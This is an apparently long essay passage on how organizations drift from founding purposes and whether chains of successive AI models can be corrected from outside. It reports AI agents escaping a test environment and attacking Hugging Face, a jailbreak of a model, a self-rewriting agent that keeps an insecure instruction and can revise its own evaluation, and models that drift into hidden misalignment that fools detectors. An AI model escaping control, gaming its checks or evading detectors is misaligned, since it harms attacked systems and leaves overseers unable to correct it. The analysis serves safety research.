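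Their son William and other relatives sued Princeton in 2002, claiming that it did not take seriously the aim of preparing students to work for the federal government, especially in international relations. They wanted to move the money to another institution. Princeton University's *Understanding the Robertson v. Princeton settlement* (2008) quotes the foundation's charter, which describes a school where people may prepare for "careers in government service", with particular emphasis on international affairs. The charter did not set a minimum number of graduates who had to enter government, so a school could fit this description even if many of its graduates took other jobs.

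A disagreement over who managed the money also contributed to the dispute. In 2002, the board held the first contested vote in its history, over a plan to replace the volunteers who managed the investments, including William Robertson, with professionals. Robertson told Ollwerther, in *Robertson lawsuit settled*, that the family and Princeton could have resolved this and an argument over building costs "in a heartbeat". If so, one of the best-known attempts to enforce a donor's purpose might never have happened without the disagreement over investment management.

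The case lasted 76 months and never reached trial. Each side spent about $40 million or more on lawyers, for a combined total of over twice the original gift. In the settlement of December 2008, the family's foundations received $90 million plus interest, most of it from the disputed fund. Of this, $40 million covered legal costs and $50 million went to a new foundation to prepare students for government service. Princeton kept the rest of the fund, at least $600 million, for the same graduate programme.

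Both sides said they had upheld the donors' wishes. But the settlement, the most expensive correction in this history, dissolved the old foundation and with it the family's three seats. Princeton now controls the fund alone, and the family no longer has the standing to ask for another correction.

Few heirs have that standing. American law generally doesn't let donors enforce the terms of a completed gift and leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general, for whom charities are usually a small part of the job. Observers told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that colleges had not expected a donor's heirs to be able to complain. The plaintiffs in this case included the three directors the family had appointed, which probably helped.

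A donor who does get into court can still lose. Elon Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million when it was purely a nonprofit, and sued over its later change of structure. He asked for $134 billion and a return to the nonprofit form (Legum, 2026, *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*). Musk also owned a competing AI company, so he had more to gain from the suit than protecting OpenAI's founding purpose. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

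### The members of the National Rifle Association

Members can act much faster than courts if they have a vote. Veterans of the American Civil War founded the National Rifle Association (NRA) in 1871 to improve soldiers' marksmanship. By the mid-1970s its leaders wanted to move the headquarters from Washington to Colorado and put more effort into conservation and outdoor sports. At the 1977 annual meeting in Cincinnati, members who thought the association should fight gun control used its rules to remove those leaders in one night and put Harlon Carter in charge. The NRA became the political lobby it is known as today.

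It is hard to say whether this was a correction. The rebels believed they were saving the association from leaders who had lost interest in its purpose, and a plan to spend more on nature conservation does look like drift for a rifle club. But the founders did not have a national campaign against gun laws in mind either. The members enforced the mission they wanted in 1977, and the same rules would have let them choose a focus on hiking if most of them had preferred it.

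The members' vote also did not protect the NRA from its later leaders. Wayne LaPierre ran the association from 1991 until January 2024, while members kept electing a third of the board each year. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued in August 2020, alleging that LaPierre and other executives had spent charitable money on themselves. A jury found against them in February 2024, and the court issued its final judgment in December.

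The court refused James's request to dissolve the NRA, as Insurance Journal (2024) reports, and the NRA pays no fine but instead collects money from its former executives. The court ordered more transparent board elections and barred everyone who had served on the audit committee between 2014 and 2022 from returning to it, according to Newsday. The NRA must also hire a court-approved compliance consultant, according to the ABA Journal. LaPierre has to repay $4.3 million and may not serve as an officer or director. An appeals court later upheld both orders, as the Finger Lakes Daily News' *NY Court Upholds $4.3M Judgment Against LaPierre* reports.

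These results are substantial, but they came 52 months after the lawsuit began, and the dates in the audit committee ban suggest that supervision had been failing for years before that. They also have little to do with the mission. New York law requires an association of this kind to spend its money properly and keep its directors informed, whether it teaches shooting or lobbies Congress. James's lawsuit would not have threatened an NRA that had abandoned its founding purpose but kept honest accounts.

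### The conditions for OpenAI's restructuring

Attorneys general have more leverage when an organization needs something from them. OpenAI began as a Delaware nonprofit in 2015 and later raised money through a for-profit subsidiary. In 2024 it proposed a new structure in which the nonprofit would no longer oversee the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) notes that OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity. Jennings began a review in October 2024 and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

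A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations that lacked standing to sue petitioned California Attorney General Rob Bonta in April 2025 to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused the group of "serious misconceptions" about its mission and plans. But OpenAI changed the plan that year, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware accepted the new version in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and the nonprofit stayed in control.

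The conditions are more specific than those in most charters. The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Those directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. A safety committee of the nonprofit can stop the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires senior people from the company to be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. The nonprofit must also give 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change in the company's mission or control.

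These safeguards have weak points. Bonta must be notified of changes but cannot veto them, so to stop one he would have to persuade OpenAI or go to court. The nonprofit keeps its powers of appointment only while it holds special Class N shares, which its board may decide to give up. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Bracy (2026) points out that these shares would also keep the nonprofit in charge if it sold its entire 26% equity stake. That protects the mission if the nonprofit runs short of money, but makes it depend even more on the judgement of the nonprofit's directors. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that this control "is illusory", because the nonprofit had never been seen to impose its values on the business.

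A year later, nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sat on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page by critics of the restructuring. California had required one more director who served only the nonprofit, besides the chair of the safety committee. OpenAI met that condition when Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined about six weeks before the deadline. But if the nonprofit has to overrule the company, most of its directors will be voting against a board they also sit on. The nonprofit does have ample resources. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) takes that figure from a New York Times report of December 2026.

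The first serious test came in July 2026, when about 700 of OpenAI's experimental AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for roughly two and a half days. OpenAI said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports that Delaware subpoenaed the company a year after approving its new structure. California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September and sued on November 16. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), one of the main allegations is that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27.

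The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the inquiry and answered subpoenas mostly with material that was already public. OpenAI's spokesman said that the company had engaged constructively and that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has decided who is right. If the allegation is true, the regular meetings did not give Bonta the information he needed, and he had to rely on the powers he has over any business.

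California is suing both the nonprofit and the company for unfair business practices and for creating a public nuisance. It could bring the same claims against a company that had never promised to benefit anyone. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) describes a separate investigation by 42 state attorneys general into user safety, data practices and the protection of children, all areas in which any company has duties.

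The attorneys general had their clearest effect on OpenAI's mission before the restructuring, when they could withhold their consent. It took them a year, without a trial, to keep the nonprofit in control. Once they had consented, they went back to investigating harm after it had happened. Attorneys general have no such opportunity when an organization changes its purpose gradually and never needs anyone's permission.

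### Ben & Jerry's and directors whom investors cannot remove

Another approach is to appoint people whose only job is to protect the mission and whom nobody can dismiss. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a group of independent directors who would choose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to preserve Ben & Jerry's "social mission". Fried and Reiter call such people self-appointed mission guardians and count OpenAI's nonprofit directors and the trust that appoints some of Anthropic's directors among the few other examples.

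For about twenty years the directors and Unilever settled their disagreements in private. In July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of its Israeli manufacturer. Supporters of Israel organized boycotts, several American states sold their Unilever investments, and an activist investor got involved. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the manufacturer what it needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories it controls. The directors had considered such sales contrary to their mission, but now had no prospect of stopping them. Unilever split off its ice-cream business in 2025.

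Critics of such arrangements usually expect guardians to do too little, because they face constant pressure from founders, investors and staff with shares. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much, and harm both the investors and the mission. They cite OpenAI's failed attempt to dismiss Altman, after which some of the researchers most concerned with safety left to start competing companies. They consider Anthropic's arrangement less risky because it has what they call a kill switch, which lets a large enough majority of shareholders abolish the trust and remove the directors it appointed. They expect future companies to copy this.

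The two failures are weak evidence that guardians are generally worse than useless. Fried and Reiter point out that Unilever lost billions in market value and that its chief executive resigned, but Unilever had other troubles at the time, including a failed bid for a large consumer health business. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the directors won many of their private arguments during the twenty quiet years or hardly any.

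The kill switch also has a drawback. Guardians who know that investors can remove them will be most careful when investors' wishes conflict strongly with the mission, which is when guardians are needed to protect it. Fried and Reiter see this caution as an advantage, which makes sense if the main danger is a reckless guardian. Someone more worried about gradual commercial drift would see it as the weak point of the design. Both sides can agree that a formal right to overrule investors is worth little if staff, customers and investors can make it too damaging to use.

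### What rare correction does to the forecast

These cases fit poorly with the idea that outsiders continually pull organizations back to their purpose. Even if a dispute like the Robertsons' came along once in forty years and removed half of the drift, the average correction rate would be about 0.017 a year. With a new leader every seven years, the surviving share of drift would be 0.89 instead of 0.12, and the error would settle at about 9 instead of 1.1.

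If outside correction is mostly weak, organizations have run for long periods with little of it, and their record is closer to the AI case than it first appears. Something else would then have to explain why most charities, universities and hospitals remain recognizable after ten leaders, even though hardly anyone ever sues them.

### The founder's purpose and society's norms

Organizations hold to their mission partly because every new leader has been shaped by influences outside the organization. A charity director appointed at fifty has spent decades with parents, teachers, colleagues, newspapers and laws that the charity had no part in producing. Such a director will usually refuse to steal from the poor, even if the previous director did. Like the newcomers in Jacobs and Campbell's experiment, who could look at the point of light for themselves, each new leader brings a fresh view of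 what is acceptable. Every succession therefore brings this correction without a lawsuit.

But outside pressure pulls an organization towards what society currently approves of, which may be far from what the founder wanted, especially if the founding purpose was unusual. In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organizations in the same field become similar partly because of pressure from governments and others they depend on. Organizations that are unsure what to do also copy others that seem successful, and managers who went to the same kinds of schools and belong to the same professions tend to bring the same ideas with them.

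The Adam Smith Institute's *The Betrayal of Founders* gives the Ford Foundation as an example of drift from a founder's aims. Henry Ford distrusted professional charity and believed in self-help. The foundation he and his son set up in 1936 now spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year on social justice, and his grandson Henry Ford II resigned from its board in frustration. The institute campaigns for free markets and believes such drift generally goes to the left. The AI companies Lévesque describes, which started with public-spirited aims and moved towards profit, are a counterexample. In both cases the organizations became more like others in their field, as DiMaggio and Powell would have predicted.

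It is a mistake to treat the founder's purpose and society's norms as a single anchor. The disputes above look quite different once they are separated:

| Dispute | Time taken | Standard applied |
|---|---|---|
| Robertson family v. Princeton | 6.4 years, no ruling | The donors' purpose, as their family understood it |
| NRA members' revolt | One night | The mission that members wanted in 1977 |
| New York v. NRA | 4.3 years | Law on charitable money |
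| Review of OpenAI's restructuring | One year | The founding mission |
| California v. OpenAI | Four months from attack to lawsuit, undecided | Law that applies to any business |
| Ben & Jerry's directors v. Unilever | About one year | The social mission, as the directors understood it |

People tried to enforce a founding purpose in three of the six cases. The directors of Ben & Jerry's failed, the Robertsons got a payment but lost their seats, and only the attorneys general in the OpenAI review clearly got an organization to change course. New York's case, which rested on ordinary law, ended in a court order that the NRA had to obey. Six cases chosen for their fame are weak evidence of how often each kind of enforcement succeeds, but it is plausible that society's norms are easier to enforce than a founder's purpose. Legislators, courts and newspapers maintain those norms every day for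 everyone, while a founder's purpose often has only a few relatives and old employees to defend it.

Departing from a founder's purpose can also be an improvement. Stephen Girard, a Philadelphia banker who died in 1831, left his fortune to a school for poor white orphan boys. The school kept to his terms for more than a century and admitted its first black pupils only in 1968, after years of protest and litigation. The change was a drift from Girard's purpose, but by the norms of 1968 it was a long-overdue correction.

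A developer that can align its models must still decide what successive models should be aligned to. It might want the models of 2060 to have the aims it wrote down in 2026, or to follow what society accepts by then, including changes that nobody foresaw. Organizations have a discouraging record of preserving their original aims, because founding purposes are vague, few people defend them and each new leader dilutes them. They have a better record of keeping up with society, but much of that success comes from leaders who grew up outside the organization.

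## Whether AI handoffs have an outside anchor

A charity's new director brings views shaped outside the charity by parents, teachers and newspapers. A new AI model is built by the company that trained the previous one, possibly with older models doing most of the work. This suggests that a chain of AI successors has no outside anchor, meaning a standard or authority that the chain does not produce and that can correct it. If so, nothing outside the chain would stop errors from accumulating as models replace one another.

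### Incomplete contracts

The best support for this claim comes from the economics of contracts. No contract can cover everything, because the parties cannot foresee every situation and a court may be unable to verify some of the things they care about. Economists call contracts with these gaps incomplete, but firms and workers rely on them every day. In 2018 the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argued that these contracts work because courts supply implied terms where the text is silent, and shared norms let both parties guess what those terms would be.

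Suppose an employer pays a worker to carry boxes across a room, and somebody later puts a vase in the way. The contract does not mention vases, but the worker walks around the vase because she knows the employer would object to a broken one and a judge would probably agree. A robot given a numerical reward for each box it delivers has only the equivalent of the written contract. If the straight line is quicker, the robot gets more reward by knocking the vase over.

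Any statement of aims for a chain of models will have gaps like this, and each successor will meet situations its predecessors never faced. A charity's directors fill such gaps with norms they share with donors and the courts, so their answers tend to stay within limits other people accept. Models without those norms would fill the gaps with whatever their training happened to favour, and the next model could build on those answers.

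Part of this argument is out of date, because the robot in the example has no information except its reward, whereas today's models first learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Nearly any of them could predict that the employer wants the vase intact. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recommended building something similar, an AI that can reproduce the reasoning people use to connect a contract to the institutions around it. Human writing also gives a model information about human norms that did not come through its predecessor, much as the newcomers in Jacobs and Campbell's experiment could look at the light for themselves. This benefit shrinks if older models write or select more of the text.

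The rest of the argument still holds, because knowing a norm is different from being held accountable for breaking it. The worker who smashes the vase may lose her job or have to pay for it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did so even though they had presumably learned from plenty of text about computer crime. Nobody can fine a model or take it to court. The law applies to the company that runs it, so a chain of models has an outside anchor only if someone can correct the company and the company can still correct the models.

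### Replacing every copy at once

When a charity changes its director, most of the staff stay and remember how things used to work, which might delay a change of purpose by a couple of years. A developer, however, can replace every working copy of a model on the same day. If those copies do a company's research, no colleague remains after a full handoff who would notice that something has changed, so there might be no delay at all.

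Companies can withdraw a model within hours of a government order. Anthropic did so in June 2026, when it withdrew its two newest models from every user (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

Replacing all copies of a model at once speeds up repairs as much as it speeds up drift. A director who wants to return a charity to its purpose may have to wait years for reluctant staff to retire, while a developer that finds a fault in a model can replace all the faulty copies together. Simultaneous replacement is a disadvantage mainly when nobody notices the fault, because no predecessors remain in place to point it out.

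A developer can also keep the old model in partial use. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company sends requests blocked by the new model's safeguards to the older Opus 4.8. Customers also remember how earlier models behaved, and a developer can store those models for comparison. An AI handoff would lack any institutional memory only if the developer chose that or was careless.

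### Outside checks on AI developers

In 2026, the chain of AI handoffs could be corrected from outside, and the clearest example is the US Commerce Department's order of June 12. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the department told the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Rozenshtein notes that the government had never enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The department probably relied on a type of letter that imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation.

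The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. David Sacks, the White House's former lead adviser on AI, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work, and that all eight of the other models it tested could write the same code. The government lifted the controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The company also promised to give government partners early access to its most capable future models and their safeguards for testing.

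An outside authority removed a leading developer's best models within hours, obtained a change in 18 days and secured a role in testing their successors. Of the charities and companies in the earlier disputes, only the National Rifle Association faced anything as fast, on the night its members revolted.

But this episode is little evidence of whether outsiders could correct a model's aims. The government was worried about what users might do with Fable 5, and nobody alleged that the model was pursuing the wrong ends. Rozenshtein also calls the letter "standardless". The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, and the Secretary of Defense celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to break with Anthropic. An authority that applies no stated standard can correct a series of models, but it can just as easily steer them towards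 whatever current officials prefer, and those officials are also replaced over time.

Since then the government has created a more permanent arrangement. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration finalized a framework for the most advanced models in early August and declined to publish it. The think tank considers the framework "voluntary" in name only. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, points out that it is unclear which models the framework covers. Because the government and developers keep the standard private, outsiders cannot hold either of them to it in the way that judges and journalists can hold a charity to a charter they can read.

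The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, works from a published law. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed both companies in an investigation it began in the summer. Each company received a 50-page demand for documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy and marketing. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency then demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on the day the company was presenting its planned share sale to investors. Anthropic has said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in the design of its models.

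Design changes would affect later models as well as current ones, as an anchor must. The FTC's power covers unfair or deceptive practices, not whether a model has good aims. However, the request for marketing materials suggests there may be an indirect way to regulate aims. If a company advertises that its models follow certain principles and they plainly do not, the advertisement may be deceptive. A developer's public promises could then work somewhat like a charter, and the FTC is better funded than the enforcers of most charters.

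The share sale is a further check, since a company that sells shares to the public must disclose its risks to buyers. Curi notes that Anthropic's filing warned investors to expect disproportionate government scrutiny. Investors can punish a developer for a scandal, and customers can leave. But both groups mostly care about products, and their pressure often conflicts with the mission, as the earlier cases showed.

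Outside auditors come closest to checking alignment itself. In December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to set up their own safety teams and appoint outside auditors before the end of the year. They also promised controls that "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas", with minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The stated purpose is to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. This is narrower than checking the models' aims, but it does concern what they do on their own.

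Stan (2026) observes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies also hire the auditors, and an auditor who depends on the client for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The NRA's audit committee shows that an oversight body can exist for years without supervising much. Even so, AI developers in 2026 face more outside scrutiny than most charities ever do. It is unclear whether that scrutiny would survive a long chain of handoffs.

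### Review that arrives too late

Outside review has to finish while it can still make a difference. The table lists the length of several reviews and the number of AI handoffs that would occur during each, assuming one handoff every two months.

| Case | Length | Handoffs in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 18 days | None |
| Attorneys general and OpenAI's restructuring | One year | 6 |
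| New York v. NRA | 52 months | 26 |
| Robertson family v. Princeton | 76 months | 38 |

By the time an annual audit came out, six newer models would already have followed the one it described. The audit would still be useful if the company could trace a fault through all six, but a fine or a repair for the old model would not fix any faults the newer ones had inherited. The reviewer has to check each later model for the fault, and the longer the review takes, the more models will have inherited it.

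The mismatch gets worse if the models work faster than people. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt suggests that AIs about as capable as the best human experts might run more than 30 times as fast as people. At that speed, pausing for a two-week review would mean losing about 14 months of work at human speed. A company whose rivals did not wait would be under great pressure to shorten or skip the review. Greenblatt expects that even asking people for advice might eventually be too slow.

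### Checkers from the same lineage

The obvious way to speed up review is to have AI do it. Anthropic already has a Claude model check proposed changes to its code, and an outside auditor with more material than any team could read will probably use AI too. Some of the best models for the job come from the companies under audit, so a formally independent auditor might leave the actual checking to a model closely related to the one being checked.

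If two checkers each miss 10% of serious faults and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of faults get past both. But if they share most of their blind spots, the second might miss 60% of the faults that the first missed, and 6% would get past both. A developer who had assumed independence would have underestimated the share of missed faults by a factor of six. Using another company's model as the second checker should help, though perhaps not enough, since Qwen3 and Phi-4, which come from different companies, turned out to share a weakness.

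*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno that illustrates how a fault can persist. In the system they studied, one AI agent rewrites another and can also rewrite its own method for doing so. Roesner and Kohno tampered with the tasks that measured the system's progress, so that some involved self-signed security certificates, which no independent authority has vouched for. In response, the rewriting agent added a standing instruction to skip checking whether certificates are genuine. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, and they continued to do so even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks.

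The clean tasks did not remove the fault, presumably because skipping the check did not lower anyone's score. An outsider who read the instructions and knew something about security would have spotted it quickly. Pu and colleagues add that a system that can revise its own evaluation can raise its scores by changing what it measures. They also say that a system that can revise the procedures for auditing or undoing changes can weaken oversight of everything that follows. They list evaluator independence as an open problem.

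### Systems that correction cannot reach

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because the model ran on servers where the company could switch it off. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that if a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can run a copy, and the developer loses control. A court could still order a recall, but the developer could not carry it out. The same would be true if the weights were stolen, or if a model copied itself to computers its developer did not know about.

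A system can also become too useful to correct, even if it never resists correction. According to Rozenshtein, both sides wanted a quick settlement in June, the government because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. That dispute concerned two models that had been on sale for three days. Officials would hesitate far longer before switching off models that ran hospitals and payment systems. Similarly, OpenAI's directors had the right to dismiss Altman, but the consequences of using it proved too severe.

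Outright resistance is the worst case. Greenblatt thinks people will no longer be able to contain AIs that work against them once those AIs pass some level of capability. Nobody knows where that level is, but OpenAI already lost control of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and those agents were far from the kind of system Greenblatt has in mind.

Each of these losses makes the next more likely. People who check too slowly hand the checking to models. Models with shared blind spots let faults through, and one of those faults might be a tendency to evade correction.

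### The Basin of Good Deference

If the outside anchor fails, the remaining hope is that the chain corrects itself. Greenblatt develops this idea for a developer that is running out of time. Deferring to AIs here means letting them do virtually all the work of building their successors, handling other dangers and making strategic decisions. Greenblatt thinks doing this in a hurry is hugely risky and would much prefer to buy more time, but says it may be the best option left.

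The first AIs would only need to be aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors better in all three respects, without taking over or causing a catastrophe. Greenblatt calls this range of starting points the "Basin of Good Deference". In the terms used earlier, the AIs' own work would keep the surviving share of error below 1.

The conditions are demanding. The AIs must not be scheming, meaning secretly working against people while appearing to cooperate. They must also do honest, careful work on questions where nobody can check the answer, such as how much risk to accept in building the next model. Greenblatt aims for judgement about as good as that of the best human experts in safety research. The AIs would have to maintain that standard through the equivalent of decades of work, even as they learned more about their own situation and as ideas spread and changed among them.

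They must also remain corrigible, meaning that people can still correct them. Each generation would answer to a group of people, or to an institution that people ultimately run, and would pass its corrigibility on to the next. Greenblatt would hand over to AIs only slightly more capable than the job requires, since weaker systems are easier to oversee and less likely to scheme. People could also keep some tasks for a while. If the AIs were good at research but poor at strategy, for example, people could keep making strategic decisions until later models improved.

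Staying in the basin takes extra research effort, which Greenblatt measures as a percentage of the effort spent on capability. If making the next model more capable takes 100 units of work and keeping it trustworthy takes another 50, the extra effort is 50%. It might be negligible, or ten times the capability work. Greenblatt expects it to become small eventually, but the AIs have to be able to do the extra work before some other danger arrives, such as a rival's less careful system. They may not know how much effort is enough, because trustworthiness is hard for them to measure too.

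Greenblatt tentatively guesses that, given a good start and perhaps a month to spare, the AIs would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks. But Redwood Research's essay mostly assumes that someone has already dealt with scheming, which Greenblatt considers a large fraction of the difficulty. If the chance of a good start were 50%, the overall chance would be about 45%, assuming a bad start always ends badly. Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like the basin exists and says it is unclear how it works, but worries more that it may be very hard to reach.

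This proposal also keeps more of the outside anchor than it might seem to, because a chain of corrigible AIs still has an authority outside it. But that authority seldom acts, and it depends on the AIs' continued willingness to listen. If that willingness faded over several generations, people would have no separate means of restoring it.

### The Alignment Drift Hypothesis

The main reason to expect alignment to fade is the Alignment Drift Hypothesis, which Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal set out in November 2025. According to this hypothesis, an aligned AI will generally become misaligned after enough successive modifications, even if developers select for alignment every time, provided that their measures of alignment are fixed and unreliable.

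They illustrate it with an imaginary agent that has a long-term memory. As the memory grows, the agent's attitudes shift, sometimes because it has thought about moral philosophy and sometimes for no apparent reason. The developers detect the shift with lie detectors and adjust the training until the detectors no longer flag anything. Then the agent drifts again. Each round removes only the copies whose drift is detectable, so hidden misalignment becomes more common.

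The paper compares alignment to the heat in a warm pot. A pot in a cold room cools unless a burner keeps it warm, and the burner eventually runs out of gas. Selecting for alignment may likewise stop working. When developers train a language model against a fixed scoring system for too long, it finds answers that score well without being good, for instance by using words like "wedding" that the system scores highly.

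They then raise a serious objection to their own comparison. An aligned model is rare and specific, but so is a misaligned model that fools every detector, so random changes should not favour one over the other unless there are many more ways to be secretly misaligned than to be aligned. That may be true, but they knew of no test of it.

The first toy model simulates 10,000 agents that differ in how readily they drift and how easily developers can detect it. Developers catch the fast-drifting agents early, so the remaining agents are increasingly stable and alignment falls surprisingly slowly, with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The loss between rounds 10 and 100 is about the same as the loss between rounds 100 and 1,000. But this result depends on starting with plenty of very stable agents. With fewer of them, misalignment builds up and becomes undetectable before the drift slows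 down.

The second model represents ordinary training, which adjusts a system gradually instead of discarding bad copies. It has four parameters, one of which is the detector's bias. If the system is 80% aligned and the bias is 10 points, the detector reads 90%. Whenever the detector reports a problem, training makes the system a little more aligned and the detector a little less accurate. The paper compares this to hammering a nail into a box on a slippery floor, where each blow drives the nail in but also pushes the box away. Alignment eventually collapsed, but it held up in a version with a small penalty for distorting the detector. The penalty reflects the idea that a system might have to damage its own useful abilities to fool the detector.

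A weakening detector matters more as the chain of handoffs gets longer. In the error model used earlier, the error settles at 2 if developers remove half of it at every handoff. If the share they remove starts at half but shrinks by 5% with every handoff, the error reaches about 4 after 20 handoffs and 10 after 42, and it is still rising.

The evidence from real models is mixed. In the paper's experiments, two models were fine-tuned and then given dilemmas in which obeying the law conflicted with protecting themselves. In one, an AI could either advise lawmakers honestly about off-switch legislation or mislead them. The 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model hardly drifted. GPT-4o mini became more misaligned and then less so, which the hypothesis does not predict. The paper also cites DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which its developer did not train to be harmless or honest but whose written reasoning looks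 mostly benign. The self-distillation chains described earlier fit the first half of the hypothesis better, since small changes added up to a large loss of safety. But nobody selected for safety between the rounds, so the chains do not test the second half.

Clymer and colleagues guess that the hypothesis will prove either inaccurate or harmless, because drift may be too slow to matter or developers may keep improving their measures. This brings them closer to Greenblatt than the two ideas suggest, since the hypothesis concerns fixed measures, while AIs in the Basin of Good Deference would keep inventing better ones. It is still disputed whether the measures would improve faster than faults developed that could escape them, and how anyone could tell. A detector that the chain designed and trained every generation against would give poor evidence on that point, and one that outsiders built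 and kept secret would give much better evidence.

The case for optimism ends with a thought experiment about an authoritarian country whose citizens start out loyal and turn against the regime about once a decade on average. The regime spends a tenth of national income on finding rebels, with brain scans at every front door and staged uprisings to lure them out. On this view, such a country might well stay loyal, since many religions and ideologies have lasted with far less. But we mostly hear about the ones that lasted, and the comparison leaves out who operates the scanners. In a chain of AI handoffs without an outside anchor, the models doing the inspecting would come from the same population as the models that might rebel.

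## Predecessors that build their successors instead of choosing them

A retiring charity director who wants a like-minded successor can recommend her deputy, brief the candidates and lobby the board. She can't decide what the candidates learned from their parents, where they worked before or what the board will ask them. An AI that builds its successor may control the equivalent of all three, by writing the text the successor learns from, the reward (the score a model is trained to raise) and the tests used to decide whether the successor is ready.

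Choosing a successor here means picking among candidates whom other people have formed, and a board usually makes the final decision. Building a successor means forming the candidate. Real cases mix the two. A company may groom an internal candidate for ten years, although he was already an adult when it hired him. An AI developer may train several versions of a model and release the best one.

AI models already help build their successors. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic made some of its training data. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote and improved requests from imaginary users with ethical dilemmas, and rewrote the answers to fit the company's constitution for Claude, a document on how the model should behave. The researchers chose Sonnet 4 because Claude Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehaviour they wanted to remove. If Opus 4 had been building its successor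 alone, it might not have found a reason to give this job to another model.

### One mistaken belief in two successions

Suppose the director of the charity that lends to farmers believes a loan has helped a farmer if the farmer repays it. This is often true, but some farmers repay by selling their only cow and end up poorer. Nobody has ever asked the director about this belief, and she doesn't know it is wrong, so she isn't concealing anything.

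When she retires, she will probably favour a candidate who admires the charity's repayment rate, and the board may agree with her. But the candidates formed their views elsewhere, and one may have run a rural clinic and seen families sell their animals to pay a debt. Her mistake could also come to light in the board's interviews, in conversations with loan officers who visit the farms, in a donor's evaluation or after the first bad harvest. If the candidate's experience and these four other occasions each have an independent 30% chance of exposing the mistake, the charity has an 83% chance of discovering it.

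Suppose an AI model with the same belief runs the lending and builds its successor. It writes training examples in which good loan officers pick the borrowers most likely to repay, and it rewards the successor for high repayment. One of its test questions is which of two farmers the charity helped more, and the answer key lists the one who repaid. The successor gets full marks. Adding four more tests would hardly make the mistake more likely to be found if the model wrote those answer keys too.

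People or data that the model's belief has not influenced could still reveal the error. A person might read the answer key and object, or a survey that the model did not design might show that farmers' incomes are falling. The successor's training data may also include accounts of farmers ruined by debt, but the reward would train it to ignore them when deciding on loans.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

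In this example, an inspector who read the training data carefully could find the mistake, but that is not always possible. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output is unrelated to the trait.

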